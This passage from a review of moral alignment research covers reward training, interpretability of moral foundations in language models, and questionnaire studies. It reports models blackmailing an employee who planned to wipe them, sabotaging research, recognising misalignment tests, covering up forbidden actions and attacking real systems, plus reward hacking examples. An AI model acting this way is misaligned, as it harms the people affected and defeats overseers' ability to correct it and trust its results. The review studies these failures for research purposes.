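Here another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores the player's reasoning from 0 to 4. It checks whether the reasoning is consistent with duty-based ethics, whether it is of good quality, whether it supports the action the player took, and whether the player is gaming the score. Nobody compared the judge's scores with human moral judgements. The player could also learn to write arguments that the judge scores highly, whatever it does in the game. It could then betray its partner, keep the higher payoff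 and still earn some points for a well-argued justification.

*MoralReason* (2025) used rewards for reasoning to teach models to apply a chosen moral framework, and the models also applied it to scenarios that were not in their training. Developers want this because they cannot write out every scenario in advance. The result shows that a model can learn to follow a framework consistently, but it does not show that the framework is a good one. The scenarios were also questions to answer, so the models' decisions had no consequences for them to deal with.

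Text games come closer to testing how a system behaves. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) returns to the MACHIAVELLI games and includes an agent that, like the one with the artificial conscience, is trained with a penalty for predicted harm. It also includes an "oracle" agent that can see the games' own moral labels. This is a useful comparison because some games may be impossible to complete without acting immorally. The paper mainly proposes adjusting an agent's choices while it runs, without retraining it. A hospice that changed its policy on night visits might prefer this method, since retraining takes time.

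A system sometimes earns its reward in a way nobody intended. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) gives the example of an agent rewarded for every person it rescues from the water, which would likely learn to push people in. The hospice could make the same mistake by rewarding its scheduler for each pain crisis it resolved, which would favour letting pain build up first. Penalising reported crises instead might teach the scheduler to discourage reports.

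In that paper, the agent learns its moral reasons from a human-like judge who tells it when it has failed in a duty. The suggested remedy is for the agent to learn its reward from the same judge too, so that the judge's understanding of a rescue shapes its behaviour as well as its reasons. This would probably rule out pushing people into rivers, because any judge who saw it would object. It wouldn't help with failures the judge can't see, such as those caused by a scheduler that discouraged reports of pain.

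### A separate model for each value

A single reward also hides conflicts between values, because a number that combines care and authority doesn't show which one outweighed the other. In *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation*, Dognin and colleagues (2024) trained a separate model for each moral value, then combined the models' answers according to context.

Training each of these models requires a reward that measures how well an answer expresses the model's value. Labels like those in the Moral Integrity Corpus can supply this reward. The care model then gets a high reward for answers that express care, the authority model for answers that express respect for authority, and so on. When a user sends a message, the combining system uses features of the message to choose suitable answers, then merges them into one.

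If the daughter asked what to do, a care model's answer might be to get somebody to her father tonight, and an authority model's might be to keep trying the manager. A good combination would be to ring the deputy manager and the on-call doctor. Averaging the two answers into vague advice about seeking support would be a bad one.

*Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion* (2026) uses a similar design but combines the answers in a more elaborate way. Five models, one per value, each write an answer. GPT-4.1-nano splits the answers into short "moral units", and the system pools them and forms every possible pair. If each answer yields six units, there are 30 units and 435 pairs. A classifier scores each pair on all five values, which gives five rankings of the pairs. The system then combines the rankings in rounds, stopping when they no longer differ much or when it reaches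 a fixed limit.

The evidence that such systems improve anything is weak. Dognin and colleagues relied on ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. Suppose the reference answer is "You should send the nurse now". The answer "You should not send the nurse now" would leave the man in pain, but it scores about 0.92 out of 1 because it uses all six of the reference's words and adds only one (precision 6/7, recall 1). "Get somebody to him tonight" would get him help, but it scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

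The later system uses BERTScore, which compares the activations that a language model computes for the two texts. This gives credit for paraphrases, so it would score "get somebody to him" more fairly. But it can still give a sentence and its negation a high similarity score. Both measures also treat the reference answer as correct, so a system can score well by imitating any moral mistakes in it. Someone has to read a combined answer to judge whether it is morally better, preferably without knowing which system wrote it.

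Combining moral theories by context also raises a theoretical problem. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, point out that judging actions by their consequences only works if the agent can predict the consequences, which it often can't. They therefore argue that the weight of each theory should depend on the circumstances. Their formal version of this idea violates the weak Pareto principle, the seemingly commonsense rule that if every theory ranks one action above another, the combined ranking should too.

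A made-up case shows how that can happen. The scheduler can ask a doctor to visit or arrange a phone consultation. The visit scores 9 and the phone call 8 under a theory about outcomes, and they score 3 and 2 under a theory about rules, so the visit scores higher under both. But the effects of the visit are hard to predict because the doctor has other patients, so the outcome theory gets a weight of only 0.2 for the visit, compared with 0.8 for the phone call.

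Visit: 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.2

Phone call: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8

The phone call wins although it ranks first under neither theory. Szabo and Modgil see this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined in different proportions. They conclude that the problem lies with methods that ignore context. A developer could just as reasonably conclude that the weights should stay fixed within any one decision, and that any doubts about the doctor's visit should be included in its score. The daughter would find it hard to accept a decision that went against both theories.

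### Teaching the reasons

The clearest evidence about teaching reasons comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its researchers had put models in fictional dilemmas and found that some behaved very badly. In one dilemma, a model handling a company's email discovers that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe the model and that he is having an affair. Some models tried to blackmail him.

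Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would prevent this. They first generated about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting a similar temptation and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

The researchers then changed how they made the examples by giving the model extra instructions, while it wrote its responses, to think carefully about its role and be open about its uncertainty. They removed those instructions before training. The AI still never misbehaved in the examples, but it now tended to discuss the ethics of the situation, where before it had often ignored the chance to misbehave. Training on these examples lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data lowered it to about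 1%.

In the next dataset, the user faces the temptation instead of the AI. The user has a reasonable goal, could reach it by breaking a norm or getting around some form of oversight, and asks the AI for advice. The AI gives a careful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Training on this advice worked as well as training on the largest set of temptations, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The effect also carried over from conversation to action, since in the tests the model had to use tools by itself and nobody asked it for advice.

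Most of the improvement came from the quality of the advice about dilemmas in the training data. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, only slightly lower than with no training.

Kutasov and colleagues think the advice works because it teaches ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. That is plausible, but a rewritten answer can differ from a first draft in other ways, such as being firmer or more thorough. In one of their side results, misbehaviour fell further when they put an instruction to stop at nothing in front of well-behaved examples during training. This suggests that the model learned something from the contrast between the instruction and the conduct, apart from any reasons in the text.

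The study's most useful comparison came from separate automated audits, which looked for many kinds of misconduct in situations unlike the training examples. Training on temptations improved scores on the temptation tests but didn't reduce misbehaviour in the audits. The model trained on advice did best of those compared. Anthropic had used the temptation examples to train a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which hardly ever resorted to blackmail in the test but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

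A model can also score low on a misalignment test because it recognises the test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on methods for examining models' internal workings, describes how Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests and turned out to have recognised that they were tests. The experimental models in *Teaching Claude Why* couldn't have read about the blackmail scenario in pretraining, because Anthropic published it later. But they might still have suspected a test because the email about an affair turned up at such a convenient moment.

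### Documents, stories and what they leave out

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on ordinary-looking text, which they generated: documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably. They suspected that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what pretraining taught it about AI characters, many of whom come from science fiction and behave badly. In support of this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Few if any of the stories involved anything like blackmail, but training on a large enough set reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

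The improvement survived later reinforcement learning, which is important because an improvement that later training erased would be useless in a finished product. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (May 2026), Anthropic similarly reported that teaching a model the content of its specification beforehand improved how it generalised from later alignment training. This order seems to help because a model that already knows the principles can treat an example of good conduct as an instance of them.

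A model might learn to recite the constitution without changing its behaviour. Among Kutasov and colleagues' models, those that recalled it better also tended to commit less blackmail, which is evidence against pure recitation. But the models gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?", even after further training. Their answers about Claude reflected its intended views more fully than their answers about themselves did, which is a version of the gap between describing moral knowledge and using it.

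The three temptation tests also don't measure whether a model notices a problem that nobody has pointed out, or how hard it tries to help, and both matter a good deal for the hospice. In all three tests, the right thing to do is to refrain, so an agent that never did anything beyond its instructions would get a perfect score. The same agent would leave the man in pain until seven in the morning. The instructions that produced the best training examples also encouraged restraint, telling the model to keep to established rules, argue openly against unjust ones and leave the final decision to humans. This is decent guidance for a scheduler that has already noticed the problem, since following it would lead the scheduler to ring the deputy manager and explain why.

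### How far the lessons carry

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

This is mostly consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*. Kutasov and colleagues found that one kind of training carried over and another didn't, and Lindsey's "often" allows for both results. *Teaching Claude Why* also warned that its methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating, and that its audits couldn't cover everything. Its experiments used fairly small models from 2025.

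Lindsey drew on more recent events. Anthropic had applied the new methods to every model it released from Opus 4.5 onwards, and Lindsey reports that Claude and other systems had since attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The models might have behaved worse without the training. But if advice about dilemmas had taught them principles in the full sense, we would expect them to apply those principles in cybersecurity work too.

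*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports more encouraging results. AI agents designed training to reduce ten known failures, including deception and a tendency to flatter users. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in audits made up of long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

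Training can carry over quite well when somebody has already defined the failure and built a way to measure it. Training against deception, for example, can carry over to a new deception benchmark because both address the same failure. But a scheduler that files a message about pain under appointment changes isn't deceiving or flattering anyone, and its developers may not learn that this is a failure until a patient's daughter complains.

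## Checking whether moral knowledge is represented inside a model

If the scheduler files the daughter's message under appointment changes, it may not have represented her father's suffering at all, or it may have represented it but not used it. The output is the same in both cases, so some researchers examine the model's activations. They collect activations for labelled cases, find a direction that corresponds to each moral foundation, test it on new text and break it into finer features. Then they shift the activations along that direction to see whether the model's answers change.

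### One direction for right and wrong

Early work looked for a single direction running from wrong to right. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) gave BERT questions such as "Should I lie?" and turned its activations for each question into one list of numbers. They computed the line along which these lists differed most, which accounted for about 26% of the variation. Good actions fell towards one end and bad ones towards the other. They used an action's position on the line as its moral score, from −1 to 1.

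BERT's scores correlated at 0.78 with the answers of 29 students and at 0.79 with those of 234 online participants. It scored "killing" at −0.9 but "killing time" at 0.4, so its scores didn't depend on the verb alone. It also scored "eating meat" at −0.6, close to its −0.7 for "eating humans", while the online participants gave eating meat 0.8.

The result depended on verbs the team had picked in advance as good, neutral or bad. With randomly chosen verbs, the scores correlated only moderately with people's answers, or not at all. Schramowski and colleagues did not claim that BERT understood morality, and they warned against using it for advice. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth et al., 2022) later applied the method in five languages. The models' moral biases differed between languages, but these differences didn't necessarily match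 the differences in what people believe.

A single score, like a single reward, also fails to distinguish between kinds of moral violation, since ignoring a dying man's pain and overriding a manager might score equally badly.

### Finding a direction for each foundation

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for separate directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They studied seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each before and after post-training, for a total of 14. The models had 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

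The dataset combines the Moral Foundations Vignettes with new ones that GPT-5-mini wrote in the same style, giving each foundation at least 200. Experts reviewed the new vignettes, and 39 people who rated a mix of new and original ones judged the acts in both about equally wrong. The original set also includes acts that are odd but not immoral, and these were expanded in the same way to serve as a social-norm control. Both kinds of vignette describe someone's unusual behaviour in a sentence, so comparing them should cancel out much of what they share.

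The team ran every vignette through each model and recorded the activation at the end of the text, at every layer. For each foundation, they then calculated a difference in means:

v = (a − b) / |a − b|

Here a is the average activation for, say, the care vignettes, b is the average for the contrast vignettes, and |a − b| is the length of the difference between them. Dividing a − b by this length gives a direction vector of length 1.

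Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation works the same way with two. Suppose the care cases average (3, 1) and the contrast cases average (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), and dividing it by its length, 2, gives the direction (1, 0). A new post's score is the sum of the numbers in its activation, each multiplied by the matching number in the direction. A post at (2.5, 0.4) scores 2.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.5, which is closer to the care average of 3 than to the contrast average of 1. The post's second number doesn't affect the score because the two groups have the same average on it.

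A direction could instead reflect some other difference between the groups of vignettes, such as length or negative tone. The vignettes were all about equally long, and the moral ones were not uniformly more negative. Loyalty vignettes were more positive on average than the social-norm ones. The directions are therefore unlikely to simply reflect negative tone, but they could still depend on the vignettes' particular subjects or style.

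### Testing the directions on Reddit posts

To check this, Yu and colleagues tested the directions on the labelled Reddit comments, which they had not used to build the directions. They kept only comments with a confident label for a single foundation. If the care direction captures something general, comments about care should score higher on it than non-moral ones.

All seven models that had only been through pretraining showed a statistically significant difference for every foundation, 35 differences in total. The models must therefore have learned from text alone to separate the foundations, before anyone trained them to be good assistants.

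The separation was modest, however, between 0.16 and 0.71 standard deviations. In a typical pretrained model, a randomly chosen authority comment would have a higher authority score than a randomly chosen non-moral comment about 61% of the time. The figure for loyalty is 56%, and guessing would give 50%. These numbers are slightly high because the team reported whichever layer separated the comments best.

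A hospice couldn't rely on a detector this weak. But the model may distinguish the foundations better than these directions do, since each direction came from short vignettes and was then applied to messier comments.

Post-training affected the models differently. It increased the separation for care by 0.35 standard deviations in Llama-3.1-8B and for sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral-7B. It reduced the separation for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B and barely changed Llama-3.1-70B. Post-training also made the directions more consistent in the Llama models. In Llama-3.1-8B, non-moral comments scored higher than moral ones, contrary to expectation, at a third of the layers before post-training and at only 4% afterwards.

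Yu and colleagues conclude that post-training selectively rewires moral structure that pretraining has already created. That fits their measurements, but weaker separation between moral concerns in Qwen doesn't mean that it behaves worse. A model could respond to two concerns in the same helpful way and have less need to represent them separately.

### Breaking a direction into finer features

A direction for care may combine several things, such as injuries, insults and looking after children. A sparse autoencoder can help separate them. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few features from a long list. The one for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has about 131,000 features and uses 64 for each piece of text. It might rebuild the activation for the daughter's message mostly from features for physical pain, family and medication.

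The autoencoder's features come without labels. To interpret them, the team chose the ten features at each layer closest to each foundation's direction, then searched 50,000 web documents for the passages that activated each feature most. GPT-5.1 described what each feature's passages had in common, and five people with expertise in the theory checked the descriptions and corrected about 8% of them.

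Some features were encouragingly specific. Llama had separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress, and a hospice would want its scheduler to have both. Other features fit their moral categories only loosely. One "authority" feature responded to job titles like "assistant professor", and another to the tone of polite, expert answers. A feature for the quality of medical evidence was classed under fairness. The team found no loyalty features that GPT-5.1 could label with confidence, and attributes this to having too few documents.

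Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) give a stronger reason for caution in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They found that the supposedly moral features they had identified were mostly detecting the word "morally". In one autoencoder for Llama-3.2-1B, 91 features distinguished moral prompts, which ended in "is morally", from neutral ones with endings like "is typically". They then swapped the last words. The features' average activation fell from 0.150 to 0.007 on moral prompts that now ended in "typically", and rose from 0.001 to 0.096 on neutral prompts that now ended in "morally".

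The vignettes don't end in "morally", so Yu and colleagues avoided this problem. Still, a feature's label describes the text that activates it, and the feature may have little effect on the model's answer. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) make this point about individual neurons in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*. On 54 moral prompts, about 5% of the neurons their tool listed as active had descriptions related to ethics. They warn that this small share doesn't mean ethics plays a small role, since many neurons without such a description could contribute to moral reasoning. An ethics neuron near the top of the list might also have no effect on the model's answer.

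### Steering along a direction

To find out whether a direction affects answers, researchers add some of it to the activation while the model runs:

new activation = old activation + strength × v

In the two-number example, a strength of 0.5 moves the post from (2.5, 0.4) to (3, 0.4), which makes it look more like a typical care case. A strength of −1.5 moves it to (1, 0.4), and its care score falls to the average for the contrast cases.

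Yu and colleagues steered the models while they answered the MFQ-2, using seven strengths from −20% to +20% of the activation's usual length. They scored each item as the average of the ratings 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model gave each rating. If a model gave 60% to a rating of 4 and 40% to a rating of 5, its score for that item was 4.4. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the questionnaire score increased roughly linearly with steering strength. The two exceptions were care and authority in the post-trained version of Qwen3-30B.

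The team tried every layer, so a combination passed if even one layer responded this way. A response can also be linear but small. By the slopes they give for Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest push moved a score by about 0.08 points on the five-point scale before post-training and 0.28 points after it. Post-training also made the Mistral model easier to steer, but it made the Qwen models two to four times harder to steer. In the 11 models that the team checked, the strongest push lowered scores on a general knowledge test by at most 2.25 percentage points, so steering didn't work simply by breaking the models.

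They also steered four of the models with the sum of the ten autoencoder features closest to each foundation. In 17 of 20 cases, this moved the questionnaire score more than the original direction had, but it also lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on the knowledge test by about 3.4 points.

The MFQ-2 and the vignettes both come from moral foundations theory, so the team also tried a questionnaire from outside it, on general values such as benevolence and tradition. They pushed the models from authority towards care, which should, for instance, raise benevolence and lower conformity. The scores changed as predicted in 64 of 84 cases (76%). That is better than chance, but the cases weren't independent, because two of the six outcomes were broader scores that included some of the others. A push towards care should also make answers to a question about political views more liberal, but only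 four of the 14 models moved that way.

### How the foundations relate to each other

A model could have one general detector for moral content, several unrelated ones, or several that overlap. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares these possibilities in three small OLMo models. It covers liberty as well as the usual five foundations, and finds a direction for each by training a probe instead of taking a difference in means. Each probe learned to distinguish moral sentences about one foundation from neutral sentences matched in length, structure and topic, and its learned weights served as the direction.

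The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how similar they are. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the six moral directions had an average cosine of 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. Probes for six non-moral concepts, including tense, topic and sentiment, averaged 0.013, almost exactly a right angle. The moral directions were therefore distinct but shared something that the non-moral ones did not.

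The shared part appeared early in pretraining. The average cosine rose from 0.06 at the start to a peak of 0.34 after 5,000 steps, then gradually fell to 0.29 as the directions grew more distinct. This supports the finding that models acquire moral structure before post-training.

The directions may share something other than morality. Sentences about cruelty or betrayal are usually upsetting, and the probes could all be responding partly to that. Ruling this out would require a set of probes built from upsetting but morally neutral sentences, such as ones about floods or lost pets. Reblitz-Richardson mentions such a control but did not run it. The choice of neutral sentences also strongly affects the results. When the non-moral concepts were all compared with one shared pool of neutral sentences, their average cosine rose to 0.53, twice the figure for the moral concepts.

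Moral foundations theory predicts that the individualizing foundations lie close together and the binding ones form a separate group. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this at any layer. Care most often paired with sanctity, and liberty was closer to authority than to care or fairness.

The test for the split was very weak, though, because there are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three. The p-value is the chance that a division would look at least as good as the predicted one if all ten were equally likely. Even if the predicted division had ranked first, p would have been 0.10, so no result could have met the usual threshold of 0.05. The predicted division never ranked above fourth, so the data don't support it, but a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

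Each probe also had only 64 training sentences for 2,049 adjustable numbers, so many different directions would have separated the sentences perfectly. To see how much the choice of sentences mattered, Reblitz-Richardson retrained each probe 200 times on random resamples. In the middle and later layers, the new directions had an average cosine of just over 0.8 with the originals, which corresponds to an angle of up to 37 degrees. Any grouping of the foundations depends on much smaller differences, such as that between a cosine of 0.19 for care and authority and 0.33 for loyalty and authority.

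Directions built from other texts matched even less well. When Reblitz-Richardson rebuilt the directions in the 7-billion-parameter model from 30 of the original vignettes, five per foundation, their cosines with the first set ranged from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty. Some mismatch was inevitable with so few vignettes. But at 0.07, the two "authority" directions have almost nothing in common, so it would be risky to treat either as the model's concept of authority.

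Yu and colleagues had larger samples and more varied models, and they didn't find the predicted groups either. Loyalty and authority were very close together in all 14 models. In 12, fairness was closer to authority than to care, and sanctity was separate from all the other foundations. Both studies found loyalty and authority close together, but their results for sanctity differed, which suggests that its position depends on the models or the texts. The absence of the predicted groups is less surprising given that Atari and colleagues found a single cluster of foundations in most of the countries they surveyed.

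### Dilemmas

Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on 15 kinds of dilemma, one for each pair of foundations. In one example that sets care against authority, similar to the hospice case, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony.

If a model built its representation of this dilemma entirely from care and authority, the dilemma's direction would be a mixture of those two directions. Suppose care is (1, 0, 0), authority is (0, 1, 0), and the dilemma is roughly (0.25, 0.24, 0.94). Squaring the dilemma's first two numbers and adding them gives 0.12, so care and authority account for 12% of its direction. The actual average at each dilemma's best layer was also about 12%, compared with 4% for pairs of foundations unrelated to the dilemma.

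The models therefore represent these dilemmas partly in terms of the right foundations, and usually draw on both about equally. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the other 88% represents the conflict itself, so that the model represents both moral claims as conflicting before it produces an answer. The evidence for this is thin, because the dilemmas were short stories while the single-foundation examples were plain statements, and the study's own analysis suggests that much of the remainder reflects this difference in style. Each dilemma probe was also trained on only 16 pairs of sentences, and random error in a probe's direction would lower its overlap with any other direction. A better test would compare stories about the nurse in which care and authority support the same action with stories in which they conflict.

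### What the geometry implies about human morality

Yu and colleagues argue that their results support theories with several moral foundations over theories that reduce morality to harm, because models trained on human language ended up with separate directions instead of one.

Separate directions for different kinds of story show that a model distinguishes them, but they are weak evidence against a harm-based theory such as dyadic morality. Defenders of the theory can accept that people and models know the difference between a story about treason and a story about incest, as long as perceived harm drives the condemnation in both. The team acknowledges that it is unclear how its results relate to dyadic morality. A more relevant experiment would be to suppress a model's representation of harm and check whether it still condemns taboo acts that hurt nobody.

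Separate directions are also easy to find for labels that aren't moral foundations. The probes for tense and topic reached perfect accuracy. If researchers choose five or six labels that a model can tell apart, they will generally get five or six directions. When Reblitz-Richardson had a program group moral sentences by their activations without using labels, the groups barely matched the foundations, scoring at most 0.03 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match. The models contain information about the foundations but don't seem to organise their moral knowledge around them.

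Even a perfect match would reveal more about what people write than about how they judge. A language model learns mostly from the reasons people give, which on Haidt's account come after the judgement. If people write about purity when they condemn incest, a model will learn to connect the two, whether or not purity influenced their first reaction. Liberty's closeness to authority may have a similar explanation, since people who write about oppression often mention whoever is in charge. Psychologists still have to study people to learn how human minds are organised, and the models are more useful for suggesting hypotheses to test.

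### Whether a model uses what it represents

Whether a model relies on the moral foundations matters more to a developer than whether they match human psychology. Liga and colleagues tested this in 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of phrases that differed in a word or two, such as "comforting a crying child" and "mocking a crying child". Some pairs concerned morality and others etiquette (greeting or avoiding the host at a party), prudence, taste or the quality of evidence. Five people who didn't know the intended categories confirmed which one each pair belonged to.

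The team then looked for the attention heads that affected the verdict. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier words. The team ran a model on the phrase about mocking, but replaced one head's output with its output from the phrase about comforting. If the verdict improved, that head had contributed to the original verdict. In each model, they picked the ten heads that stood out most on moral phrases.

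Those heads were just as important for judging manners or prudence as for judging morality. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on the other pairs, was 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. Silencing them removed a fifth to a quarter of the model's preference for the better phrase on both moral and non-moral pairs.

After a few examples, the models could still tell the categories apart, correctly completing sentences of the form "this is a matter of..." 81% to 92% of the time. In eight of the smaller models, the researchers removed or swapped the direction that carried this information. This usually weakened the moral verdict by only 2% to 11%, though in one model it didn't have the expected effect. So the models represented mocking a child as a moral matter, but this information contributed little to their verdict that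 it was bad.

This isn't necessarily a defect. People may judge a theft and a rude remark using some of the same mental processes, and a scheduler could respond properly to pain through a general sense of what is bad for somebody. But it does support Freire and colleagues' warning about decoding, since a developer whose probe found care represented in the scheduler might wrongly conclude that the man was safe.

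Steering is better evidence than a probe, but it can also mislead. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, studied a feature in the small model Gemma 2 2B that responds to names the model doesn't know. When researchers push this feature very high, the model declines to answer questions about the person or film named. But its behaviour barely changed when Che and Li set the feature only to values it takes on ordinary questions. The refusals therefore don't show that the model normally uses the feature to decide whether it knows enough to answer. The large push probably worked through mechanisms the model doesn't normally use.

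One recommended test is to swap the values a model naturally produces between matched inputs. For a hospice's AI scheduler, a developer could record its internal value for suffering on a message that says a patient is sleeping comfortably, and copy it into a message that says he is in pain. If the scheduler then left him until morning, it must have been relying on that value. Copying the value from the pain message into the comfortable one would test whether the value is enough to get a nurse sent. This kind of test has succeeded in a small model, where a set of features for matching verbs to singular or plural subjects reproduced most of the natural behaviour.

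Yu and colleagues used much weaker steering than the steering that made Gemma decline to answer, and scaled it to each model's activations. But they set the maximum strength by how well the models still did on the knowledge test, which doesn't establish that ordinary text ever produces such activation values. Their results show that the directions can influence moral answers, but not how much the models rely on them without steering.

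The answers were also only ratings on a questionnaire, so an intervention that raises a model's agreement with statements about compassion might not change how it draws up a nursing rota. The team notes that it didn't thoroughly measure effects on refusals, bias or toxic language, any of which could matter in a real product.

*Echoes of Deeds* (2026) comes a little closer to conduct by steering models' choices with directions that represent a history of good or bad deeds. In seven of eight models, steering one way made the moral choice more likely and steering the other way made it less likely. The same directions also shifted decisions in a separate collection of moral stories, but steering worked both ways in only five or six of the eight models, depending on the measure. A scheduler has to find the daughter's message in a queue of forty and then change the rota, and a direction that changes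 a choice between two written options may not affect either step.

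## Testing what a model notices, says and reasons about moral questions

A hospice that buys a scheduling agent probably can't examine its activations, but it can ask the agent questions. In most research on the morality of language models, researchers likewise give a model a questionnaire, a story or a dilemma and score what it writes.

### Questionnaires written for people

In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) gave the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire*, an existing psychological survey of moral concerns, to Google's PaLM and four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. They asked every question 50 times and kept the most common answer. They measured how far each model's five scores were from the average scores of liberals, moderates and conservatives in three groups: anonymous internet users, American students and Korean students.

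When given no political instruction, most of the models came closest to one of the conservative averages. The GPT-3 version DaVinci2 differed from conservative internet users by a total of 1.23 points across the five foundations, and from liberal ones by 4.03. The team suggested that the training text might lean slightly conservative. But being closest to a conservative group can mean very little, since PaLM was 0.90 points from conservative Koreans and 0.93 from moderate ones. DaVinci2 also gave all five foundations fairly similar weight, which is typical of conservatives, but a model that answered every question near the middle of the scale would do the same.

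Telling DaVinci2 that it was politically liberal moved its scores closer to those of real liberals, but telling it that it was conservative moved its scores further from those of real conservatives, mostly because it then gave fairness too little weight. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that the model had learned a caricature of conservatism from its training text.

They also tested whether the scores were related to behaviour. They searched for the instruction that raised each foundation's score most, then gave DaVinci2 each of these instructions before asking it to donate to the charity Save the Children.

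| Instruction to the model | What it was meant to bring out | Average donation |
|---|---|---|
| It would sacrifice itself for its country | Loyalty | $145 |
| Some people are more important than others | Purity | $112 |
| Rich and poor deserve equity | Fairness | $108 |
| It believes in traditional roles | Authority | $98 |
| It is politically liberal | Liberal outlook | $96 |
| None | – | $93 |
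| It does not like to cause harm | Care | $88 |
| It is politically moderate | Moderate outlook | $79 |
| It is politically conservative | Conservative outlook | $24 |

Donations did vary with the instruction, and the team took this as evidence that questionnaire scores are connected with behaviour on other tasks. But each instruction could have affected the donation directly. For example, mentioning self-sacrifice might make a model give more, whether or not the model's response involves loyalty. The amounts are also hard to explain by the moral foundations. An instruction to avoid harm did not increase giving to a children's charity. The conservative instruction usually led DaVinci2 to refuse to donate, although conservatives tend to value loyalty and the loyalty instruction produced the largest gifts.

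Simmons (2022), in *Moral Mimicry*, found that when a prompt gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or OPT models a liberal or conservative identity, they justified their views in the moral terms associated with that side. This skill is useful for understanding an opponent, but it also makes a questionnaire score hard to interpret, because the score may reflect whichever character the prompt suggested.

A third early result came from *Are large language models moral hypocrites?* (2024), in which Nunes, Almeida and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 both the questionnaire, which covers principles, and the Moral Foundations Vignettes, in which respondents rate how wrong particular acts are. Each model was reasonably consistent within each test, but its principles didn't match its verdicts on the acts. According to *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review from Lazar's research group, MINT Lab, questionnaire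 scores accounted for 17% to 38% of the variation in people's vignette ratings, compared with 1% to 10% for the models.

"Hypocrites" is a strong word for models whose questionnaire answers don't predict their verdicts. The questionnaire doesn't predict people's verdicts very well either, which is partly why Clifford and colleagues wrote the vignettes. Two scores can also only correlate if both vary, and Yu and colleagues cite research in which models' questionnaire answers varied much less than people's. A model that gave nearly the same answers on every run would show almost no correlation even if its principles and verdicts were perfectly consistent.

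### Newer models and the American average

More recent models look less conservative. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) tested 21 models from six companies on 116 of the vignettes, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-R1. On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than Clifford and colleagues' American respondents had, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. The ratings of larger and more capable models differed more from the Americans' ratings than those of smaller models from the same company.

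This seems to contradict Abdulhai and colleagues, but the two studies used different tests on different generations of models. Post-training may explain part of the change. DaVinci3, which OpenAI is believed to have trained on human feedback, was already further from people's scores than DaVinci2. Kirgis found that models from the same company gave similar ratings, which fits that explanation, but couldn't trace the differences to any stage of training.

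The biggest gap was on loyalty. In the vignette about the employee who jokes with competitors, for example, a model may see little wrong because what he says is true. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which companies directly train models for. Research that MINT Lab summarises supports this. When 20 models had to choose between truth and loyalty, they chose truth 93% of the time.

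A model can differ from the American average without being at fault, but some benchmarks don't clearly separate difference from fault. *LLM Ethics Benchmark* (2025) scores models from 0 to 100 on each foundation and reports the result as performance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score drops from 96.1 on care to 84.9 on sanctity, much as the human baseline drops from 95.2 to 86.1, but treating the scores as performance makes the model appear worse at sanctity. Llama 3.1 70B has a gap of 18 points, twice the human one, which is a real difference between that model and people. Whether that difference is a defect depends on how much sanctity ought to count, which a survey can't determine.

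### Other languages and cultures

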